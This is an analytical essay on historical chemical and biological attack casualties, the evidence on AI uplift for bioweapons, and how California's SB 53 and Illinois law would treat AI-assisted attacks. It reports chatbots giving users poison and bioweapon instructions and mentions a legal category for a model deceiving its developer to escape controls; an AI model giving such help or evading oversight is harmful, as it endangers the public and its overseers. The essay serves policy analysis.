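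Tin, Pepper and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks*, report that the deadliest chemical attack, by a religious sect in Uganda in 2000, killed 200 people, and that the Tokyo subway attack injured the most, 5,500. The Uganda killings account for 22 percent of all deaths from chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, and the Tokyo attack accounts for 41 percent of all injuries.

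Both maximums are doubtful, since the Ugandan deaths did not all happen at once and most of the people counted in Tokyo had slight injuries or none.

Castro-Delgado and colleagues also list a maximum of 65 deaths for tear gas and 60 for nerve agents and related chemicals. They do not identify these attacks or explain how the victims died. The GTD counts everyone killed in an attack, including people killed by guns or explosives, so the chemicals may have caused few of the deaths. The two entries cast some doubt on the claim that no private group has killed more than fifty outsiders with a chemical weapon, but they do not refute it.

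The same ambiguity affects START's other database. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used it to count 980 deaths between 1990 and 2020, while Binder counts only 546 over a longer period. This is probably because Binder includes only people whom the CBRN material killed, while Tin, Cheng and colleagues used the database's total deaths. If so, how a court treats blast deaths could affect more than 40 percent of the recorded toll.

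### What the databases leave out

Neither of START's main databases includes attacks by governments, so both omit Halabja, Ghouta and the other state cases. Those attacks killed far more people than all the non-state attacks in either database. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of terrorism, but the totals then understate how many people chemical weapons have killed.

Both also omit crimes without a political, religious or similar motive, although the AI laws do not require one. Some of the deadliest individual attackers were ordinary criminals. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose plots each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Only one was known to have an advanced education.

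The 48 attacks in START's criminal database injured an average of at least 66 people each, compared with about 21 in its database of ideological attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers deliberately added several noteworthy older cases to the small criminal database. Still, it suggests that a count limited to terrorism can miss some of the attacks most likely to cross the fifty-person threshold.

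The starting date can affect casualty counts even more than the motive. The GTD lists 806 injuries from biological attacks, but Tin, Cheng and colleagues found only 59 in the database that begins in 1990. The Rajneeshee poisoning in The Dalles, which made 751 people ill, accounts for almost all of the difference. *Potential biological weapons threats* summarizes an older count by the researcher W. Seth Carus, which includes ordinary crimes. Carus found 19 actual uses of biological agents outside government in the twentieth century, with 10 deaths and 990 casualties in total. The Rajneeshee poisoning would account for about three-quarters of those casualties.

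All these researchers depend on public information. Tin, Cheng and colleagues warn that the database may miss events in countries with weak or restricted news media. Public records also leave out any attack that doctors mistook for a natural outbreak. Large numbers of deaths are hard to hide, so the missing attacks were probably smaller on average than the known ones, and a complete record might have a lower average death toll.

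### What none in 33 can rule out

The 33 biological attacks that Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone counted killed nine people altogether, so none killed more than fifty. But 33 attacks are too few to rule out a small chance of one that deadly. If one biological attack in 100 killed more than fifty people, the probability that none of 33 attacks would do so would be 0.99³³, or about 72 percent.

Statisticians calculate how large the chance could be by assuming that every attack has the same chance *p* of killing more than fifty people and that the attacks are independent. The probability that none of *n* attacks kills more than fifty is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent. A higher *p* would make the actual record even less likely.

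Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. For the biological attacks it gives:

3 / 33 ≈ 9 percent

The 9 percent is the highest chance reasonably consistent with the record, not an estimate of the actual chance. It is still high enough to matter, because if it were the true figure, there would be about a 61 percent chance that at least one of the next ten attacks would kill more than fifty people. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent would require 300 attacks with none above fifty deaths, which would take about 450 years at the past rate of 33 attacks in 50 years.

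We can infer even less from the 12 radiological attacks in the GTD. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 25 percent, but it is less accurate for small samples, and the exact calculation gives 22 percent.

The maximums reported by Castro-Delgado and colleagues imply that at least three of the GTD's 353 chemical attacks killed more than fifty people, counting the Ugandan killings. If exactly three did, the observed rate would be 0.8 percent and the upper bound about 2.2 percent. This bound is lower than the one for biological attacks, even though some of the chemical attacks were very deadly, because the GTD records ten times as many chemical attacks.

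These calculations are based on deaths. If the Rajneeshee poisoning counted under the statute, the upper bound for biological attacks would rise from 9 percent to about 14 percent.

### Why the attacks were not independent

The rule of three treats each attack as an independent trial, which does not fit the record of biological attacks well. According to Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, a single suspected perpetrator in the United States was responsible for the vast majority of them. Several letters from one person, like Aum's repeated attempts, do not provide the same evidence as attacks by several unrelated groups.

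Tin, Granholm and colleagues counted 31 biological attacks, of which 20 involved known or suspected anthrax and five involved salmonella. If all the anthrax attacks had one source and all the salmonella attacks another, which is an extreme assumption, there would be only eight independent attempts. The exact upper bound would then be about 31 percent, more than three times the bound from treating all the attacks as independent.

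Chemical attacks are clustered too. Binder finds three main surges, by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of all attacks in START's database took place near an active insurgency. A long record can therefore reflect the abilities of only a few organizations.

The attackers also differed greatly in skill and purpose, so the chance was not the same for every attack. The upper bound applies at best to an average over the kinds of attackers who acted in those years. That average may be a poor guide to future attacks if a more capable group appears or the means available to ordinary attackers change.

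### Heavy-tailed casualty counts

The record is also hard to interpret because deaths from terrorism follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people, but extremely large ones are much more common than they would be if death tolls followed a bell curve, as human heights roughly do.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. They found that the frequency of attacks falls roughly as a power of their severity:

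P(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Here *x* is the number of casualties, and α determines how quickly larger attacks become rarer. For deaths, they estimated α at 2.38 among attacks that killed at least 12 people. The probability that one of those attacks killed at least *x* people is then about:

(*x* / 12)^(−1.38)

For 51 deaths, this gives about 14 percent. A tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 24 times rarer, whether from 12 to 120 or from 120 to 1,200. Large attacks do not become a separate kind of event at any point. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if American heights followed a similar pattern, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

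Most of those attacks involved guns or explosives. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 chemical or biological attacks with casualties. They estimated α at 1.5 for these attacks and about 2.5 for explosives. A lower α means that large attacks are more common relative to small ones. At 1.5, an attack with ten times as many casualties would be about a third as common. A power law with α at or below 2 has no finite average, so the average of a real record may keep rising as larger attacks occur.

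The estimate for chemical and biological attacks depends heavily on the Tokyo subway attack. The database attributes 5,012 casualties to it, or 96 percent of the roughly 5,208 casualties from all 19 attacks. The average is 274 casualties per attack with Tokyo included and about 11 without it. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the Tokyo figure is too high and that they had too little data for a reliable fit. Replacing the Tokyo figure with the 1,046 dead and moderately or severely injured in Byers's figures would lower the overall average to about 65.

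The totals for the other attacks are too low to include the Rajneeshee poisoning, which made 751 people ill. Adding it would have made the estimate for the largest attacks less dependent on one case. With so few attacks in the data, including or excluding this one poisoning could change the estimated distribution considerably. The data support the conclusion that a few attacks cause most of the casualties, but not a precise forecast of how often an attack larger than Tokyo will happen.

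A power law also cannot continue forever, because the size of an attack has physical limits. The difficulty of making an effective weapon could hold private groups to a smaller maximum. If so, the distribution for chemical and biological attacks might fall off sharply not far above the largest ones on record. The data are too sparse to show whether it does.

The September 11 attacks show the danger of relying on the largest event so far. A month earlier, no terrorist attack on record had killed nearly as many people. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Yet they estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 during that period and concluded that it was not a statistical outlier.

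Their estimate has the same weakness as the rule of three. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, recounts that when a statistics journal published the work in 2013, other researchers questioned how best to model rare events and whether attacks are independent and similar enough to treat as draws from one distribution. Clauset and colleagues had already called independence an idealization in 2007, since many attacks are plainly related. But correlation between attacks does not make very large ones impossible. Adam Dolnik, a terrorism researcher, similarly argued after 2001 that the absence of a mass-fatality CBRN attack so far did not rule out a future one.

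### Why so few people died

Several causes recur across the non-state attacks and the failed plots:

- **Many plots stopped before an attack.** Of the 593 events in START's database, 309 never reached an attempt. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 of those plots, and 12 of the 32 led to plans for a conventional attack instead.
- **Most attackers had little relevant expertise.** Binder finds that they generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Aum had trained scientists, but its biological program still failed.
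- **Secrecy and fear of the police disrupted the work.** Aum closed its facilities when it expected a raid and later attacked Tokyo in a hurry.
- **Some attackers did not aim for mass killing.** The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election, and the package in the Moscow park served mainly as a threat.
- **Treatment and public health measures saved lives.** Doctors revived patients in Tokyo, and preventive antibiotics probably reduced the number of anthrax cases.

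These causes often worked together, so the record does not show how many people would have died if one of them had been absent. The effect of expertise is especially hard to isolate because skilled people may reject these weapons as impractical or have no wish to kill. The lack of skilled attackers would then reflect their choices as well as the difficulty of the task.

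## What is known about AI assistance and casualty counts

The historical cases cannot show how many casualties an AI model's help would add, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is still limited. People have asked chatbots about poisons and biological weapons, and at least one terrorist cell apparently used a chatbot while trying to make a toxin, but none of the cases described below is known to have caused a CBRN casualty. In the largest laboratory trial, AI did not significantly increase the share of beginners who completed the work. In one forecast, however, the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic is about seven times higher if future models can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack.

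### Biological research and questions about poisons

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used, or tried to use, the company's Claude models for research that could also help someone make a weapon. Two involved changing viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, one involved a poxvirus's defenses against the immune system, and two involved venoms and toxins. In the poxvirus case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

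The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it reports no release, illness or death. All five cases therefore score zero on every casualty test. That zero is less informative than Aum Shinrikyo's, because Aum was trying to kill people and these scientists may have been doing ordinary medical research.

Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, fits only some of the cases. Claude's safety filters stopped the requests in one case, but the work on poxviruses, venoms and toxins went largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. In a case involving bird flu, the company judged that older, weaker models had given mainly clerical help. Outsiders can't check these judgments because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The company itself describes the cases as "evidence not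 of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

A plot in India involved a clearer intention to kill. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes how police in Gujarat disrupted it in November 2025. A doctor linked to the Islamic State had allegedly tried to make ricin, a plant toxin, for mass poisonings in Indian cities. He used search engines and at least one chatbot for research, according to a private firm's assessment that Alexe cites. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated any ricin. India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two others in May 2026 (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026).

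Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The Indian plot would therefore probably have killed fewer than fifty people with or without a chatbot. It shows that a would-be attacker turned to AI, but does not show that AI improved his chances.

The evidence is weaker still in a Brazilian case. In June 2026 police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT messages to the FBI. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a BBC report, recounts that police accuse him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and say he researched ricin and discussed attacks on schools and churches. Officers seized four bottles of unidentified substances. He denies meaning to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. A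 court released him in August, and prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September.

Many more people have asked such questions without any known attempt to act on the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked them since the summer of 2025. Some received instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The company suspended the accounts. But the number of questions doesn't measure the number of attacks, just as the thousands of calls to a health line after Litvinenko's death didn't measure the number of injuries. Some users may have been curious or testing the system, and a person with clear instructions still has to carry them out.

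### Plots with explosives, knives and guns

Extremists have used AI more often to plan other kinds of violence. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Its October 2026 paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, covers violent plots in general, so the eleven is not a count of CBRN plots. The paper also cites interviews in which members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, described using chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics.

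The attacks that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists as examples all involved conventional weapons: a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, the stabbing of three girls at a Finnish school that May, and a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Investigators found that the Las Vegas attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosives, whereas the claim that AI played a role in Tumbler Ridge comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by a victim's family. Small Wars Journal (2025), which keeps a database of plots planned with AI, likewise gives explosives as its main example of technical help.

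These cases fit the older pattern in which attackers who abandoned CBRN plots sometimes turned to conventional weapons. If AI makes a bombing or shooting easier to plan, it could reduce the appeal of a chemical or biological attack. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves what terrorists can do.

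Two years without a known mass-casualty CBRN attack involving AI are not much evidence either way. If the chance of such an attack were 1 percent a year, two years without one would still be about 98 percent likely.

### The largest laboratory trial

Controlled trials can measure uplift directly by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters turned off so that the trial would measure what the models could do.

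Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) |
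| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row. The difference in the second row falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The third meets that standard but leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. AI users also completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across all tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than of other participants completed the step.

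Hong and colleagues then pooled the results and estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together the findings suggest that AI helped people make progress but did not help many more of them finish.

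Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the main result is imprecise. The 95 percent range for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it reaches 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, that ratio would mean about 17 percent with AI, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule one out.

The study's conditions differed from those of a real plot in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, while Aum's biological program lasted for years, but they also had a working laboratory, a supply of materials and no reason to fear the police. Completing the tasks also fell short of making a weapon or hurting anyone with it.

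Studies done entirely on computers avoid the cost of a laboratory but leave out manual work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one worked through eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. A beginner who does much better on such tests with AI has gained knowledge, or at least access to it, but may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

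### Newer models and their developers' warnings

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic says that tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models, and it has released recent ones with stronger restrictions, which it describes as a precaution. The company has not shown that its current models would help someone make a weapon.

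In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. That summer it rated GPT-5 high-risk for this reason, then lowered the rating in the fall, according to The Decoder. Such ratings depend on judgment as well as test results, and a developer has commercial reasons not to restrict a model too tightly. The ratings are a reason not to assume that the 5.2 percent completion rate still holds, but they can't replace a new trial with current models.

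### The GovAI forecast

Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how many attacks to expect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the nonprofit research institute GovAI, tries to link the two with a mathematical model. Luca Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial. The model covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

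The AI scenario assumes that future systems cross two thresholds. In a randomized trial, they would have to enable an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. They would also have to help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

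Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups. Each pair of figures in the table gives the estimate without such AI, then the estimate with it.

| Group | Size | Share able to make a virus | Capable people who would try each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20 percent / 40 percent | 0.3 per million / 0.3 per million |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1 percent / 11 percent | 0.03 per million / 0.06 per million |
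| Others | 200 million | 0.1 percent / 1 percent | 0.01 per million / 0.02 per million |

The yearly chance of an epidemic is approximately the sum, over the three groups, of:

*A* × *L* × (1 − *O*) × *R* × *E*

Here *A* is the size of the group, *L* is the share able to make a virus, *O* is the share who would be caught or stopped, *R* is the rate at which capable people try, and *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Righetti sets *O* at about 67 percent for the biologists and 33 percent for the other groups, and *E* at 20 percent. An epidemic would kill an estimated 2.5 million people (range 100,000 to 10 million).

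Without AI help, these inputs give about 0.0083 unstopped attacks a year. Multiplying by 20 percent gives a yearly epidemic risk of 0.17 percent, close to the published 0.15 percent. With AI help, the same multiplication gives about 2.4 percent, more than twice the published 1.05 percent. The published figures come from simulations that vary the inputs, so the results need not match exactly, but a gap that large is a good reason to treat the published figures as rough.

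| Estimate | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15 percent | About 1.0 percent |
| Reviewers, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Righetti, deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers, deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six specialists and five forecasters with strong records, and the table gives their median answers. They thought AI would add about 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. Both figures are averages, and most years would have no epidemic. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of such an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15 percent, the same as the central estimate without AI, to about 13 percent.

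### What the forecast depends on

Two of the assumptions strongly affect the estimate. The first is that an AI tutor would make people without a doctorate twice as likely to try, as well as more likely to succeed. If the tutor did not make them more likely to try, those groups would contribute half as much to the risk in the AI scenario. So few people have tried that historical cases provide little evidence for or against this assumption.

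The second is that only 1 percent of people with STEM degrees could make a virus without AI. Adding 10 percentage points would raise that rate elevenfold. But in the laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. From that starting point, adding 10 points would raise the rate to 16.6 percent, about 2.5 times as high. AI would then matter less in relative terms, but the risk without it would be greater than Righetti assumes. The 1 percent figure could still be right, because the trial's tasks may well have been easier than making influenza and the laboratory was already equipped.

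The trial also suggests that the models of 2025 had probably not crossed the first threshold, since fewer people finished with AI than without it. The wide statistical range leaves some doubt.

Righetti acknowledges that some experts consider the whole discussion speculative and that analysis cannot remove all the uncertainty. The forecast also excludes attacks by governments and attacks with anthrax. None of the biological attacks in the historical record used an engineered virus, so the forecast covers a different kind of event from the Rajneeshee poisoning or the anthrax letters. It doesn't predict how AI would affect attacks like those, and they provide little evidence for it.

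### Whether AI can teach hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement is about what stopped earlier attackers. One view is that lack of the kind of knowledge AI mainly supplies was never the main obstacle. Scientific papers were available long before chatbots, and according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, what Aum lacked was tacit knowledge. The experts Alexe quotes similarly say that a working biological weapon still requires specialized knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practical work.

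The laboratory trial partly supports this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a task taught them things that written advice did not. Over the eight weeks, AI users also came to see the models as less helpful. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner could not easily recognize.

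The opposing view is that AI can now do part of what an experienced colleague does. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and examine a photograph of a failed experiment to suggest what went wrong. About 60 percent of the AI users in the trial uploaded images for this purpose. The AI users also had better results at growing cells, which depends partly on careful handling, and this suggests that some practical skill can be taught this way. Righetti calls a future system that does this well an "AI Lab Coach".

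The five participants who succeeded without AI complicate the arguments on both sides. Their success shows that a few beginners can learn difficult laboratory work from the internet alone, so tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier, but also that they did not need AI to do it.

How much AI helps may also differ between beginners and trained scientists. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more or less from AI on the cell-growing task, but nearly all the participants were beginners. The scientists in the cases Anthropic reported already had professional training. An AI that analyzes data and drafts a research plan could save such scientists time without teaching them any manual skill.

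Better technical advice would not remove every obstacle either. A chatbot would not necessarily have made Aum's leaders more honest with Asahara about bad results.

### From uplift to casualties

None of these trials or forecasts measures how many more people an attack like those in Tokyo or The Dalles would hurt if the attackers had AI. The laboratory trial measured completed tasks. Righetti's forecast does estimate deaths, but it assumes that AI makes an epidemic more likely without changing its toll of 2.5 million.

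Suppose that ten independent groups each attempt an attack over some period, and that each has a 2 percent chance of crossing the fifty-person threshold. Both numbers are invented. The table shows what would happen if AI multiplied that chance by the trial's pooled estimate, or by eleven, the increase Righetti assumes for people with STEM degrees.

| Assumed effect of AI | Chance for each group | Chance that at least one of ten crosses |
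|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | 18 percent |
| 1.42 times as likely | 2.8 percent | 25 percent |
| 11 times as likely | 22 percent | 92 percent |

These calculations assume that an improvement in the laboratory carries over fully to the attack. It might do so only in part, because an attacker who makes a weapon can still fail to use it or be caught first. AI could also increase the number of groups that try. With twenty groups instead of ten, the chance that at least one would cross the threshold would be about 33 percent, even if their skill did not improve.

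The exact position of the threshold hardly matters for an epidemic, because even the low end of Righetti's range, 100,000 deaths, is almost 2,000 times the 51 required. The forecast may understate how often a small group would cross the threshold. It includes no deaths from the four in five modeled attacks that do not become epidemics, although some of these could still kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

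## What the cases imply for thresholds aimed at AI-assisted weapons

The exact threshold matters much more for attacks on the scale of the historical ones than for an epidemic, and the record seems to support a simple argument that fifty is too high:

1. Past chemical, biological and radiological attacks killed few people.
2. A legal threshold should capture AI-assisted versions of those attacks.
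3. A threshold of fifty deaths does not capture them.

### Testing the argument

The claim about past deaths holds for private attackers who targeted outsiders, but not for governments. Government attacks matter less for these thresholds because governments had less need of an AI model's help.

A threshold of fifty deaths alone would miss most of these attacks, but no state has enacted one. If serious injuries also count, Tokyo and Nanjing probably qualify, while the anthrax letters and Aum's biological attacks still have too few casualties. The argument that the threshold would miss the famous attacks therefore holds for only some of them.

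Whether the law should capture such attacks depends on its purpose. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature named biological attacks among the catastrophic risks that advanced AI could pose, but did not explain why it chose 50 people. An earlier California State Assembly analysis described the bill's threshold as more than 100 deaths, so the number apparently fell by half during drafting. Poisoning people is a crime at any scale, so an attacker who stays below the threshold can still go to prison. The threshold determines whether the developer had to assess the danger beforehand and, on some readings, report it afterward. People who want the state to learn of every AI-assisted poisoning will agree that the law should capture such attacks, while people who think the law exists for disasters will disagree.

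The phrase "AI-assisted version" is also ambiguous. If it means the same attack with the same result, the model may have contributed nothing, unless the attackers would have failed without it. If it means an attack that the model made more effective, the historical casualty count no longer applies. The argument's numbers are based on the first meaning, although the worry about AI is mostly about the second.

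### A certain small attack and an unlikely large one

Defenders of the fifty-person threshold can also reply that the law applies to risk as it could be foreseen before an attack. An attack that hurt few people may have had a real chance of hurting thousands. If a developer could have foreseen that chance, the risk would have been catastrophic even though the attack failed.

Suppose a model gives expert-level help to two plots. One is certain to kill or seriously injure 20 people. The other has a 1 percent chance of killing or seriously injuring 10,000 and otherwise hurts nobody.

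| | Certain plot | Long-shot plot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of casualties | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of more than 50 casualties | 0 | 1 percent |
| Most likely result | 20 casualties | No casualties |

Only the plot with a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 casualties can be a catastrophic risk, although 99 times in 100 it would look like the less serious of the two afterward. Courts would have to decide whether a 1 percent chance is "material." In securities law, the US Supreme Court has judged whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Under that approach, the risk of 10,000 casualties would be hard to dismiss, even at 1 percent.

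The results differ more when there are many plots. A hundred certain plots would harm 2,000 people without creating a catastrophic risk, provided each counts as a separate incident. A hundred independent long-shot plots would harm an average of 10,000 people, but there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all would fail, leaving no casualties on record.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, criticizes both features of the definition. It notes that a model could threaten hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times without any "single incident" large enough to count. It also argues that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall outside the law, so the act might not protect a safety employee from retaliation for warning the government about it. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant danger to even one person.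 The example of 49 deaths is a little unfair, since an attack that killed 49 people would cross the threshold if it also seriously injured two others. The certain plot with 20 victims is a better example of what the law leaves out.

The reply that the threshold concerns risk before an attack happens also has limits, because a failed attack is evidence of catastrophic risk only if it could have succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo's release of a livestock vaccine at Kameido was not a near miss, because nothing suggests that the material could have caused an epidemic. The anthrax letters are better evidence, since the sender had a working weapon and health officials advised about 10,300 people to complete a full course of antibiotics.

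A finding of catastrophic risk also doesn't oblige a developer to do very much. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, but they choose its contents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce even a substantial risk that it has identified in a model already in use. Nobody systematically checks compliance in California. The Illinois law requires independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine considers its most notable addition. But those audits will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, which could still contain a poor estimate of the danger.

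### When weapons misuse becomes a reportable incident

In addition to its provisions on advance assessment, SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, with very different triggers.

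| Type of incident | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights | Any death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Any death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Weapons misuse, among other routes | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" |

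If someone stole a model and its misuse led to one broken arm, the developer would have to report the incident. If a paying customer used the same model to make a weapon that killed 40 people, the duty to report would depend on the phrase about materialization, which has two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. This fits ordinary speech, since people would not say a flood risk had materialized when a basement got damp. It also gives developers a clearer rule, which matters because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident.

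On the wide reading, any harm from an attack is reportable if the attack carried a catastrophic risk beforehand. The text offers some support for this, because the Legislature wrote "harm" without a number and made incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control reportable if they cause only bodily injury. The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization" seems to separate the event from its harm, whereas on the narrow reading they are nearly the same thing. The instruction to construe the act liberally also favors the wide reading.

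The legislative history is mixed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, reports that amendments had limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This excludes mere danger in those categories but leaves open how much harm is necessary. The same analysis gives the "detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that calls for immediate notice. Such a detection could come before anyone is hurt, so the example goes beyond even the wide reading, unless making the weapon is itself a harm.

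Summaries of the law often obscure the problem. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this part of the definition as harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, omitting "materialization". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online commentary, keeps "materialization" but omits "harm". The reporting page in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the full act but doesn't explain what qualifies.

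The narrow reading is probably a little more natural. But a careful developer would report under the wide reading, since failing to report an incident does far more harm than reporting one unnecessarily.

### The anthrax letters under each reading

Suppose a model had given the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters expert-level help that contributed materially to the attack, and its developer had discovered this on October 4, the day officials announced the first case.

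On the narrow reading, the number of casualties would never have triggered a report, because the attack caused only 22 known infections. Property damage might have triggered one if a court accepted all the costs in the FBI's estimate of more than $1 billion, but that figure became public only in 2005. The duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours covers only critical safety incidents, so it would not have applied either, and the developer could legally have said nothing while one known patient was dying.

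On the wide reading, the developer would first have to decide whether the attack had carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties. The number of people who later received antibiotics suggests that it had. The first infection would then be a reportable harm, with these deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California, warning to an authority about an imminent risk of death | October 5 |
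| Illinois, report to the state | October 7 |
| California, report to the state | October 19 |

The second set of letters was postmarked October 9. A warning by October 5 or 7 would have reached the authorities before that mailing, although they might not have found the sender in time. California's ordinary 15-day report could have arrived ten days after the mailing. The Senate-passed version of Illinois's SB 315 sets a 72-hour deadline, which starts once the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

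Under the wide reading, though, a developer that had concluded before release that its model posed no catastrophic risk could claim that no such risk existed to materialize. That claim should fail if the assessment was careless, because the definition depends on what was foreseeable, not on what the developer wrote down. But the state would have to reconstruct the risk after the attack, when it is hard to ignore the outcome.

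A developer can warn the police voluntarily, as OpenAI did in the case of the Brazilian farmer. A legal duty matters most for companies that would otherwise stay silent to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits.

### Expert-level help and public information

Even an attack with more than 50 casualties falls outside the weapons route unless the model provided "expert-level assistance". The act also excludes information that is already public elsewhere. Both limits reflect advice from a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group told lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

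According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a search engine can lead a user to information about dangerous pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine such information and guide the user through the work. A model's answer that combines facts scattered across 200 scientific papers is not public in a similar form, even though each fact is public. If the exclusion for public information covered such answers, it would exclude much of the help that worried the committee.

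The exclusion also covers only "information". When a model uses a photograph of a failed experiment to suggest what went wrong, it applies knowledge to one person's problem, and no website could already contain that answer. A developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the public source must be something other than a general-purpose AI model. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when someone has copied a chatbot's answer onto a public website.

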